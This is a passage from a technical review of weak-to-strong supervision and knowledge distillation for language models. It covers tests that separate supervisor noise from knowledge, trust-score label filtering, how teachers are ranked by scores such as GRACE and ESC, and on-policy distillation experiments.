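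The flip rate also suggests that chance could explain more of the 42.2% uptake rate than Goel and colleagues allow for. They assume that flips are about equally common on all questions. But if the elicited student's accuracy stays at 86.3% after retraining, the student must gain as many correct answers as it loses. A 10% flip rate then means new correct answers on about 5% of all questions, which is more than a third of the 13.7% it originally failed.

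A second copy trained on clean labels might therefore come close to the uptake rate without the supervisor's help. This calculation is rough because Goel and colleagues give one flip rate for supervisors and students together. A direct test would measure how often the second copy is right on the questions that only the supervisor got right. If it were right on about 40% of them, most of the measured uptake could be explained without the supervisor.

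A developer can train a classifier to predict from a question whether the two models will disagree, then test it on new questions. If the disagreements are pure noise, the classifier will do no better than chance. Building it on the student makes sense because what matters is whether the student can learn the pattern.

A similar test puts an upper bound on the noise. If random flips affect a share $e$ of a supervisor's answers, no model can predict more than $1-e$ of the answers from the questions alone. So if a classifier predicts 95% of the supervisor's answers to new questions, random flips can account for at most about 5% of them. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have missed a pattern.

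Predictable disagreements aren't necessarily useful, however. If a supervisor got all the longest prompts wrong, a classifier could predict its mistakes perfectly, and the student could learn them just as easily.

**A developer can check some disagreements against clean labels.** Finding disagreements requires no clean labels, so the developer can save those labels for the questions on which the models differ. Random guesses on two-option questions would be right in 14% of their disagreements with a student that has 86% accuracy, because a guess that differs from the student's answer is right only when the student is wrong. In general, the student's error rate is the benchmark for pure noise. Supervisor A is right in 23% of its disagreements before the flips and 18% after them, while B is right in 29%.

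Checking 100 disagreements would be enough to distinguish B from a coin, since the 95% interval around 29% runs from about 20% to 38%. It would not be enough for the noisy version of A, whose interval includes 14%. The share also doesn't show why the supervisor is right. A developer would want to check whether its correct answers cluster in particular topics and whether it repeats them when asked again.

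| Test | Random error | Learnable bias | Complementary knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label again | Answers change | Answers mostly stay the same | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Retrain on different data | Answers change | Stays if it comes from the model itself | Stays if it comes from the model itself |
| Predict from the question | No better than chance | Better than chance | Better than chance |
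| Check disagreements | Supervisor right about as often as the student errs | Often right less than that | Right more often than that |

The first three tests can detect noise, but only the last test can distinguish knowledge from a learnable bias, so a developer needs at least some clean labels. Real supervisors will usually show a mixture of noise, knowledge and learnable bias.

### Learning which labels to keep

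A developer can also try to remove a supervisor's mistakes, whatever their cause. The obvious method is to keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Keeping the most confident 5% to 20% helped Burns and colleagues when the labels were very inaccurate (around 60% correct), but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network to recognise the correct labels instead. It works as follows.

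1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, they record the supervisor's hidden state, which is the list of numbers inside the model, at the last layer and the final token.
3. They train the small network to predict from this hidden state whether the answer is right. Its output is the trust score.
4. The supervisor labels new questions, and the network scores each label.
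5. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The hidden state may show signs of an error that the supervisor's stated answer or confidence does not. On general-knowledge questions, the network had an AUC of 0.92 at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 98% of the labels it kept were correct, even though it was trained on a different set of multiple-choice questions. On hard mathematics problems, its AUC was 0.83, and only 69% of the labels it kept were correct.

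In one general-knowledge comparison, a 1-billion-parameter supervisor with 43.1% accuracy trained a 13-billion-parameter student. All the methods below used the same number of training examples.

| Labels used | Student's final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Random selection of the supervisor's labels | 74.7% |
| Labels with the highest confidence | 75.1% |
| Labels on which two weak supervisors agreed | 76.7% |
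| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% |
| Clean labels | 81.2% |

The trust scores worked nearly as well as clean labels and much better than agreement between two supervisors, which can both make the same mistake. Results on chess puzzles were less consistent. With supervisors from the Qwen family, filtered labels often produced better students than clean ones, but with the OLMo family, the largest student reached only 41.5%, compared with 54.5% on clean labels.

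A filter can beat clean labels because it changes which questions the student sees. The chess filter favoured easier puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this effect by choosing labels at random with the same mix of difficulty, which helped smaller students but not larger ones. They also kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions. The largest student then scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% using the supervisor's moves and 39.9% using an ordinary set of clean labels, so most of its advantage over clean labels came from the choice of puzzles. Some of the supervisor's supposed mistakes were good moves that the official solution didn't list.

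To decide how many labels to keep, a developer can use a small set of clean labels for the new task. Suppose $n$ of these questions have trust scores above some threshold and the supervisor's error rate on them is $\hat r$. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is below

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 200 such questions and $\delta$ = 0.05, the second term is 0.087, so showing that fewer than 10% of the kept labels are wrong would require an observed error rate of about 1.3% or less. With 1,000 questions, 6.1% would be enough. In one demonstration by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a 10% limit left 16.1% of the labels. Trying many thresholds and choosing the best weakens the guarantee unless the developer corrects for it.

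The method requires access to the supervisor's hidden states, so it can't be used with models available only through an interface that returns text. It also requires similar questions with known answers. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Trust scores estimate whether a label is correct, not whether the student already knows the answer. If the filter tends to keep labels for easy questions, it may discard many of the correct labels that the student would have learned most from. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't measure this. A developer who wants complementary knowledge could check how many of the kept labels differ from the student's own answers, and how many of those are correct.

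## Predicting the best supervisor before training

A developer with several possible supervisors would like to rank them without training a student on each one. Unlabelled questions are easy to collect, but Li and Cai prove that comparing the candidates' answers to them can't show which supervisor is best, however many questions the developer uses.

### Why unlabelled data is not enough

The proof uses two worlds that look identical to anyone who can't see the correct answers. Each question has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. In both worlds, the two supervisors make the same predictions:

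$$g_1 = 2u + z + v \qquad\qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

In world X, the true value is $\tfrac12 u + v$. In world Y, it is $-\tfrac12 u - v$.

Suppose the developer gives supervisor 1 a weight of $w$ and supervisor 2 a weight of $1-w$. The student drops the part of the labels that depends on $v$, so it learns to predict $(4w-2)u + z$. In world X, this prediction is off by $4w-2.5$ on $u$, by 1 on $z$ and by 1 on $v$. Because the features are independent, the student's average squared error is

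$$(4w-2.5)^2 + 1 + 1$$

This is smallest at $w = 5/8$, so the best weights are 5/8 for supervisor 1 and 3/8 for supervisor 2. In world Y, the first term becomes $(4w-1.5)^2$, and the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8.

| Average squared error | World X | World Y |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
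| Student of both, equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of both, best weights | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A developer who picks the wrong supervisor gets an error of 8.25 instead of 4.25. Training trial students doesn't help, since their predictions are also the same in both worlds. Equal weights are a good hedge in this example, because their error is only 0.25 higher than that of the best weights in either world. Li and Cai prove that no method without clean labels can guarantee a smaller loss here.

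Developers sometimes try to get around this by inferring accuracy from agreement. If two of three supervisors usually agree and the third often differs, they assume the third is the least accurate. This works when the supervisors' errors are unrelated. Li and Cai give a version of this assumption about errors that takes the student into account, and with at least three supervisors it leaves only one unknown number to estimate. But developers can't use unlabelled data to check whether the assumption holds, and language models often give the same wrong answer.

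### What clean labels cost

The only difference between the two worlds that matters for choosing the weights is the average product of the true value and $u$, which is 0.5 in world X and −0.5 in world Y. A developer can estimate it by averaging the product of each clean label and that question's $u$. With $n$ clean labels, the expected extra error from using the estimate is $1/n$, so four labels do as well as equal weights and 25 reduce the extra error to 0.04.

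With $m$ supervisors, at most $m-1$ such numbers are missing, one for each independent difference between the students they would produce. Li and Cai call these differences contrasts. If $d$ measures how many contrasts remain unresolved and $B$ is an upper limit on the average squared label, the expected extra error is at most

$$\frac{B\,d}{n}$$

With five supervisors and $B = 1$, for example, 400 clean labels keep the expected loss below 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on the student's size, so choosing weights for a student with a million features takes no more labels than for one with ten. Training the student directly on clean labels generally takes more labels as the number of features grows. In simulations, the loss roughly doubled each time $d$ doubled, as the theory predicts.

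However, this result counts only the labels needed and leaves out training. It treats the students as known, which in practice means training one on each supervisor first. It also applies only to linear students and squared error. Labeling random questions can also miss rare topics. A topic that makes up 1% of questions has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, in which case the labels can't show which supervisor handles it better.

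### A practical procedure

For a language model, a developer can combine a small test on clean questions with short training runs. The procedure below is a proposal based on the results so far, and researchers have not tested it as a whole.

1. Set aside clean questions like those the student will face, and keep them out of training.
2. Have the student and every candidate supervisor answer all of them. Use the elicited student if there are enough other clean labels to train it.
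3. For each candidate, count the questions that both models get right, that only the supervisor gets right, that only the student gets right, and that neither gets right.
4. Estimate the final accuracy each candidate would produce, and drop those that are clearly worse.
5. Run a short pilot with each remaining candidate, using the same starting student, training questions and settings. Compare the students on clean questions that played no part in the earlier steps.
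6. Do the full training run with the best candidate.

Comparing supervisors by these counts can take several hundred labeled questions. In the earlier example, the share of questions that only the supervisor got right was 2.5% for supervisor A and 6% for supervisor B. With 200 clean questions, the expected counts are 5 and 12. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so a standard significance test would detect it only about 40% of the time. With 500 questions, the difference is about 2.75 standard errors, and the test would detect it nearly 80% of the time.

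These figures treat the two counts as independent. Testing both supervisors on the same questions makes a difference between them easier to detect if they tend to get the same ones right. If B got every question right that A did, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors with 200 questions.

Predicting which supervisor will produce the better student takes many more labels, because A's estimated lead over B is only 0.6 points. If the two supervisors' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, 500 questions give that lead a standard error of about 0.6 points. The developer would need roughly 2,200 questions to make the lead twice its standard error, even if they knew the uptake and retention rates exactly. With counts from 500 questions, they can rule out a candidate that is about 4 points less accurate with the same overlap, but they can't tell whether A or B will produce the better student.

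Choosing a supervisor only by its accuracy on a small test can also be misleading. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) tested nine teachers on 100 to 150 records each and found a rank correlation of −0.07 between their scores and their students' scores. The students of the three top-scoring teachers ranked 7th, 1st and 10th out of 11. The students also trained on 2,400 labelled examples, which may have made the teachers' accuracy matter less.

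### Pilot runs

A short pilot can reveal a bad supervisor. In one experiment in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, a student started with a score of 7.10 out of 100 on programming problems. With one strong teacher, its score fell to 3.85 after two of ten training updates and finished at 3.07. With another, it fell to 4.23 after two updates and finished at 3.71. Stopping after two updates would have been the right decision with both teachers, and would have saved eight of the ten updates in each run.

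Telling two good supervisors apart is harder. The same paper ran another recipe three times from a starting score of 6.88, and the students finished at 8.86, 6.84 and 7.47. The best run gained about two points, but the average gain was only 0.84, which chance could explain. A developer should therefore run at least two or three pilots per candidate. Even with 5,000 test questions, the difference between two students' scores has a standard error of about 0.45 points if they differ on 10% of questions, which is about how much a model changes when retrained on different data. If the pilots can't separate two supervisors, the developer might as well use the cheaper one.

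A very short pilot can also make a supervisor with structured errors look too good, because students often learn the mistakes only later in training, as Burns and colleagues found. Testing several checkpoints helps show whether accuracy has started to fall. The pilot should also use the same stage of training as the full run, since the best teacher in *Ministral 3* depended on the stage.

The choice of score can change the result too. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed a student during training on competition mathematics. By step 80, its single-attempt accuracy on one test had risen by 3.1 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts had fallen by 10 points.

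### Scores from the student's gradients

Pilots take a lot of compute when there are a dozen candidates, so researchers have looked for scores they can calculate without training a student. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu et al., 2025) proposes one called GRACE, which uses the student's gradients. A gradient is the direction and size of the change a training example would make to the student's parameters.

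To calculate the score, the researchers collect four responses from the teacher to each of 512 prompts, compute the student's gradient on each response, and split the prompts into ten parts. They then compare the gradients in each part with those in the other nine:

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\text{Tr}\left(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\right)$$

$\Sigma_i$ describes the size and direction of the gradients in part $i$, and $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ describes how common each direction is in the other parts. If 90% of the other gradients point in one direction and 10% in another, a gradient of size 1 adds about 1/0.9 = 1.1 to the score in the common direction and 1/0.1 = 10 in the rare one. Lower scores are better, so GRACE ranks teachers higher when their responses require small and consistent changes to the student.

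Panigrahi and colleagues compared 15 teachers, each at eight temperatures, which control how random a model's responses are. For a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA student on grade-school mathematics, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the trained student's accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy had a correlation of 0.11. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, produced a student 7.7 points less accurate than the best one, while the teacher selected using GRACE produced a student only 0.3 points less accurate. For an OLMo student of the same size, GRACE's correlation was 0.74.

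The advantage was smaller on a harder set of mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter student, where choosing the teacher by GRACE lost 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for choosing the most accurate teacher. Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that a teacher that keeps repeating itself would produce small gradients, and therefore get a good GRACE score, even if the student learned little.

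GRACE needs complete solutions from every teacher, though only for a sample of prompts. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses only the first tokens of each solution and chooses the teacher whose opening tokens are easiest for the student to predict. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* scores how well 200 sampled solutions from each teacher suit the student, and its choices among six teachers came close to the best available.

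### Scores for on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, so researchers can compare how the student and supervisor respond to the same text. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure each model's entropy at every token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Their Entropy Shape Correlation (ESC) is the correlation between the two sequences of entropies. It is close to 1 if the models are uncertain at the same points in an answer. A lower ESC before training means the student has more to learn about where to consider alternatives, so Yang and colleagues expect a larger gain.

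They tested this with five teachers for each of two students, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, using 1,000 of the student's answers. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictor ranked the teachers perfectly. The last two columns show how many points lower the student scored with the chosen teacher than with its best teacher.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, all ten pairs | Loss, DeepSeek student | Loss, Qwen student |
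|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ESC | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lower token overlap | 0.49 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Larger gap in average entropy | 0.20 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Higher teacher accuracy | −0.01 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Larger teacher | −0.61 | 10.8 | 10.2 |

ESC ranked both sets of teachers perfectly, but this is limited evidence that it predicts the best teacher. Yang and colleagues had already tracked ESC during training for four of the ten pairs, and it rose in the two successful runs and started high in the two failed ones, so those pairs are not a fresh test. ESC may also partly reflect which teachers had extra reinforcement learning. In the Qwen set, the three teachers with such training produced the three largest gains, and a developer could have identified those teachers from the models' descriptions.

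An experiment with altered teachers suggests that ESC measures something useful. Yang and colleagues used a copy of the DeepSeek student as its teacher, but adjusted the copy's probabilities so that its entropy at each token matched that of a successful teacher. The student would have learned nothing from an unaltered copy, but it gained 2.2 points from the altered one, compared with 4.8 from the successful teacher itself.

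*Proximity over Strength* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It ranks teachers by the average log probability they assign to reasoning the student wrote before training, with the highest average ranked best. The author noticed the pattern on programming problems, then registered a prediction for mathematics before running the experiment. The higher-ranked teacher's student reached 55.2%, compared with 48.2% for the student of a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher. But a random guess between two teachers would be right half the time, so one correct prediction is limited evidence.

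Closeness alone can't make a good teacher, since the closest possible teacher is a copy of the student. In the same paper, a student taught by a copy of itself with sharpened probabilities gained 1.8 points, compared with 6.9 from the preferred teacher in a matching run. The conflict with ESC may also be smaller than it seems, because in both papers a version of the student improved by reinforcement learning was among the best teachers. Such a model may be familiar with the student's wording but uncertain at different points than the student is.

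### What correct answers add

Ge and colleagues use correct answers to measure whether a teacher can tell the student's good answers from its bad ones. They sample several answers from the student, mark each one right or wrong, and compare how likely two teachers find them. Suppose a student gets a problem right in half its attempts, and the teachers give its answers these average log probabilities per token:

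| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Teacher 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The student's answers are less surprising overall under teacher 2, so the closeness rule would choose that teacher. Ge and colleagues would choose teacher 1, because it separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Their score, TAS@K, averages such differences over problems, with weights that depend on how often the student solves each problem and on $K$, the number of attempts the student will have when it is used.

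TAS@K correctly predicted the better of two teachers in 83.6% of 177 comparisons, against 49.2% for the teacher's accuracy with one attempt and 59.6% with $K$ attempts. However, the comparisons involve only four pairs of teachers, tested on different benchmarks and with different numbers of attempts. Most of the advantage over accuracy comes from one pair, for which TAS@K was correct 90.6% of the time and accuracy less than 5%. For a pair of teachers tested on programming problems, accuracy with $K$ attempts predicted better than TAS@K. The score also ignores problems that the student never solves in the sampled attempts, even though a supervisor's complementary knowledge might help most on those problems.

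A developer with clean labels can also check whether a supervisor's confidence is justified. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained two small image classifiers with each of 17 teachers. The teachers' calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teachers' accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%. Softening overconfident teachers' probabilities, which leaves their answers unchanged, raised students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points with ordinary distillation. So if a student will learn from probabilities, it makes sense to correct each candidate's calibration before comparing candidates.

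### Which tests involved weaker supervisors

Most of these scores come from experiments in which the teachers were more capable than the student.

| Score | What it needs | Candidates tested | Stronger than the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Teacher's responses, student's gradients | 15 | Yes |
| ESC | Both models' token probabilities | 5 for each of 2 students | Yes |
| Closeness to the student's reasoning | Teacher's token probabilities | 3 on code, 2 on mathematics | Yes |
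| TAS@K | Teacher's token probabilities, clean labels | 4 pairs | Yes |
| Calibration error | Teacher's probabilities, clean labels | 17 | Usually |
| Supervisor's error minus misfit | A trained student for each candidate, clean labels | 8 | No |

The last row is the rule Charikar and colleagues used to choose among students they had already trained. On their molecular data, its ranking of the eight supervisors had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual ranking. But ranking the supervisors by the size of their internal representations gives a correlation of 0.76 and picks the same top supervisor, without training any students.

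The scores that worked for stronger teachers may not work for weaker ones, because wrong answers seem to matter less in the experiments with stronger teachers. Panigrahi and colleagues found that removing the teachers' wrong answers hardly changed their results. Yang and colleagues trained students only on problems that both teachers being compared had failed, and these students did at least as well as students trained on problems that both teachers had solved. In weak-to-strong training, however, the student learns from the supervisor's final answers, so it can copy the wrong ones.

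GRACE, ESC and closeness don't use correct answers, so they can't distinguish a supervisor that reinforces what the student gets right from one that reinforces its mistakes. A weak supervisor that made the same mistakes as the student could look like a good choice on GRACE or closeness, because training on its answers would change the student little and the student's reasoning would resemble its own. Clean questions and pilot runs are therefore safer guides for weaker supervisors, though they take more work.

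## When a supervisor is too different to learn from

In on-policy distillation, a teacher that writes like its student can be more useful than one that writes differently, even when the two teachers have similar scores. This need not conflict with the case for dissimilar supervisors, which rests mostly on experiments where the student learns from labels, because a different kind of dissimilarity matters in that kind of training.

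### How on-policy distillation works

The student learns from a teacher's reactions to its own writing.

1. The student writes an answer to a training question.
2. At each token, the teacher reads the question and the student's text so far, and calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
3. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and less likely to write the others.
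4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The usual loss adds up the KL divergence between the two models over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and answers. Researchers call this the reverse KL because the student's probabilities come first. Many implementations estimate it from the one token $y_t$ that the student wrote, using the signal

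$$\log q_t(y_t) - \log p_t(y_t)$$

Suppose the student writes "so" with probability 0.6, and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.1 because it more often writes "hence". The signal is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.8, and training makes "so" less likely. The signal would be the same for a wrong number with the same two probabilities. The loss doesn't use the correct answer, so it can penalize a harmless difference in wording as much as a mistake.

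In a successful run by Li and colleagues, the share of the two models' most likely tokens that they had in common (the overlap ratio) rose from about 72% to over 91%. These shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability throughout. Training on the shared tokens alone worked almost as well as training on the student's 16 most likely tokens, while training on the unshared ones worked much worse. The student therefore learned mainly by shifting probability among tokens it already ranked as likely.

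### Similar writing and something new to teach

Li and colleagues taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model mathematics with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers. The first was the released Qwen3-4B, which its developers had fine-tuned after pretraining, and the second was the base version of the same model, which the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The teachers had broadly comparable scores, but the second overlapped more with the student and produced a better student. The first teacher's overlap with its student eventually caught up, but that student's score did not.

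This comparison doesn't isolate similarity, because the researchers had already trained the second teacher on the mathematics problems they used for distillation. In a separate test, that teacher worked better with those problems than with other mathematics problems. Making the student more similar to the first teacher provides better evidence. When the student first trained on 200,000 of that teacher's written answers, on-policy distillation started from a higher overlap and produced a better student, though some of this gain may have come from the extra worked solutions.

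Similarity to the student was not enough on its own. Li and colleagues also compared teachers from the student's own training pipeline with versions of the same teachers after further reinforcement learning, and the further-trained versions produced much larger gains. Yang and colleagues later trained the same pairs and measured the average gain across six mathematics competitions.

| Student | Teacher | Further reinforcement learning | Student's gain |
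|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No | 0.2 points |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-7B | Yes | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | No | 0.5 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | Yes | 15.3 points |

Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, although the further-trained teachers were also more accurate. JustRL-1.5B, which is the table's first student after further training with reinforcement learning, scores slightly lower than R1-Distill-7B. Yet as a teacher it raised the original student's score by 8.1 points, compared with 0.2 for R1-Distill-7B.

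Li and colleagues then made JustRL-1.5B the student. Training it with its own earlier version, a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, as the teacher erased everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-7B scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, yet using it as the teacher lowered the student's performance to about the same level. The researchers conclude that the two teachers, which differ in size but come from the same pipeline, favour nearly the same tokens when given the student's text.

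One proposal sets two conditions for successful on-policy distillation. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have something to teach that the student did not already meet in training. R1-Distill-7B seems to have failed the second condition. When it taught the original 1.5-billion-parameter student, the loss was small from the start, so the two models' probabilities were already close. It was a bad teacher because it was too similar to the student, which fits the case for dissimilar supervisors.

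One result remains unexplained. R1-Distill-7B's average signal separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as JustRL-1.5B's did (AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that R1-Distill-7B's signals at different tokens pulled the student in different directions and partly cancelled out.

### Teachers from a different starting point

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model with each of four teachers. The most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with further reinforcement learning, was the worst, and its student stayed near 2% on a mathematics competition throughout training. The best was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with further reinforcement learning.

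The researchers explain this by comparing the teacher's average signal per token on the student's right and wrong answers. The difference was negative for the worst teacher, so its signal tended to favour wrong answers. For the best teacher, the difference also started negative but rose above zero during training. A developer who measured it only at the start might have rejected the best of the four teachers.

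Wang and colleagues' worst teacher and Li and colleagues' best one are both 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with further reinforcement learning, but they probably differ in their starting point. Li and colleagues started with the base version, which had been through the same stage of training as the student, while Wang and colleagues seem to have started with the fine-tuned release.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point directly in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. Their student was the 4-billion-parameter base model, and they averaged its scores over three mathematics competitions.

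| Teacher | Student's score | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The student itself after reinforcement learning | 35.8% | Stable |
| 8B base model after reinforcement learning | 34.5% | Stable |
| 14B base model after reinforcement learning | 33.0% | Stable |
| Released 8B model | 34.2% at its peak | Well below the teacher |
| Released 4B model after further reinforcement learning | 38.7% at its peak | Fell to 26.0% |

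When the teacher was the released 8-billion-parameter model after further reinforcement learning, the student's accuracy fell to 6.6%, below where it had started. Only the trained version of the student itself reliably passed on all of its accuracy. Distillation from that version also took about 50 times less compute than reinforcement learning needed to reach the same score, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

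The student scored highest, however, with a teacher that had a different starting point, shortly before the student collapsed. Liu and colleagues mostly judge teachers by how much of the gap between student and teacher they close, which favours teachers that aren't far ahead. They found that higher overlap before training went with a smaller remaining gap, but this doesn't show that the final score was also higher. A developer who tested the student regularly and stopped at the peak would have done better with the less similar teacher, at least in this experiment.

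Differences between the student and teacher also build up over a long answer. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from a student partway through. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. A teacher may be worse at continuing text unlike its own, so its signal is less useful late in a long answer.

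A poor signal can also reward the student for changing the length of its answers. Suppose a wrong answer of 100 tokens has signals that add up to −50, an average of −0.5. If the student adds 400 tokens that both models find equally likely, the average rises to −0.1, although the answer is still wrong. Wang and colleagues saw some students pad their answers this way and others cut them short after a safe opening. Limiting the size of each token's signal prevented both.

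### Teachers from other model families

Models from different families usually differ in training data, wording and how they divide text into tokens. Gu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CompassOPD*, aligned the tokens so that teachers from one family could grade students from another. They taught a Qwen3-4B student with each of two teachers from the newer Qwen3.5 family. One teacher scored 16.7 points higher than the other, but their students' scores differed by only 0.1 points.

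To find out why, the researchers had a Qwen3.5 model with only 0.8 billion parameters grade the same text. It was worse at reasoning than the student, yet on 70% of the text it pushed the student in the same direction as the strong teacher did. Gu and colleagues therefore split the strong teacher's signal into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log q - \log p}_{\text{ordinary signal}} = \underbrace{(\log r - \log p)}_{\text{family offset}} + \underbrace{(\log q - \log r)}_{\text{change within the family}}$$

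Here $q$, $r$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the strong teacher, the small model from its family and the student give to the same piece of text. Suppose their logarithms are −1.5, −2.0 and −0.5. The ordinary signal, $\log q - \log p$, is −1.0, so training discourages the text. This signal is the sum of the offset between the small model and the student, $\log r - \log p = -1.5$, and the change within the teacher's family, $\log q - \log r = +0.5$. The change is positive because the teacher gives the text a higher probability than the small model does, which suggests that training should encourage the text.

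CompassOPD trains on the second part only, with a term that keeps the student close to its starting point. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teacher. All the students first trained on the teacher's written answers.

| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | CompassOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.1-3B | 24.4% | 25.4% | 30.9% |
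| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.4% | 32.9% | 34.7% |

As the researchers gradually restored the offset for the Granite student, its accuracy fell steadily, which is good evidence that the offset does harm. But ordinary distillation still raised the Qwen student's accuracy by 6 points, so a teacher from another family can be worth using even without correcting for the offset.

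### Problems the teacher gets wrong

Yang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation did not work best on problems the teacher could solve, which suggests that it does not work by passing on the teacher's correct answers. They compared problems that both teachers had failed with problems that both had solved, using 7,000 of each per student.

| Student | Teacher | Gain on failed problems | Gain on solved problems |
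|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 6.1 points | 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 13.7 points | 13.4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than whether that teacher had solved the training problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that the student picks up a general way of reasoning. The teachers had only one attempt per problem, so they could probably have solved some of the problems they failed on another try. Those problems were presumably also harder, which may have made them better practice.

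The result is less strange than it sounds, because the teacher only grades the steps the student writes and never gives a final answer. It may recognise a sensible step in a problem it can't finish. The estimate that one point of supervisor accuracy is worth about six points of overlap in correct answers therefore applies only to label training, where the student can copy wrong answers.

### Two kinds of difference

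These results can fit with the case for dissimilar supervisors if the effect depends on how the models differ. A student trained on labels receives only the supervisor's preferred option, so differences in answers can affect it but differences in wording can't. Some differences in answers may reflect complementary knowledge, which would help explain why Goel and colleagues found larger gains where supervisor and student were less alike. In token-level training, the student also has to match the teacher's wording, and differences in wording may obscure the useful ones.

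On this view, the best teacher for on-policy distillation writes like the student but can do something the student can't. A copy of the student after reinforcement learning fits that description well. Some difference still helps, since Yang and colleagues found larger gains when the two models were uncertain at different points in an answer. Across their ten pairs, gains also tended to be larger when overlap was lower, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with their two 4-billion-parameter teachers. Overlap may predict gains poorly because it reflects differences in both style and skill.

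Two experiments support the part of the explanation about wording. Li and colleagues changed only the instructions around each mathematics problem, to match those from the teacher's own training, and the student's scores rose on all three benchmarks. Gu and colleagues tested putting the family offset back, but their offset comes from a small model that makes more mistakes than the strong teacher, so it contains those mistakes as well as the family's style. Fine-tuning the students on the teacher's answers beforehand had not removed the problem, which suggests that it involves more than surface style.

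Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, show that differences in wording can't be the whole explanation. They taught models made-up facts using random tables that assign a digit to every pair of digits. Because the tables follow no rule, a model can only memorise them. The student learned 20 tables and how to apply them one after another. Two copies of the student then became teachers. One learned five more tables, and the other learned to combine results from separate branches of a calculation, using only the original 20 tables. The teachers and the student had the same design and answer format.

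Students learned the second teacher's skill but missed most of the first teacher's knowledge. Averaged over four models, students of the second teacher solved 79.1% of problems with new branching patterns, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had learned nothing extra. Students of the first teacher answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of questions that used several new tables in a row.

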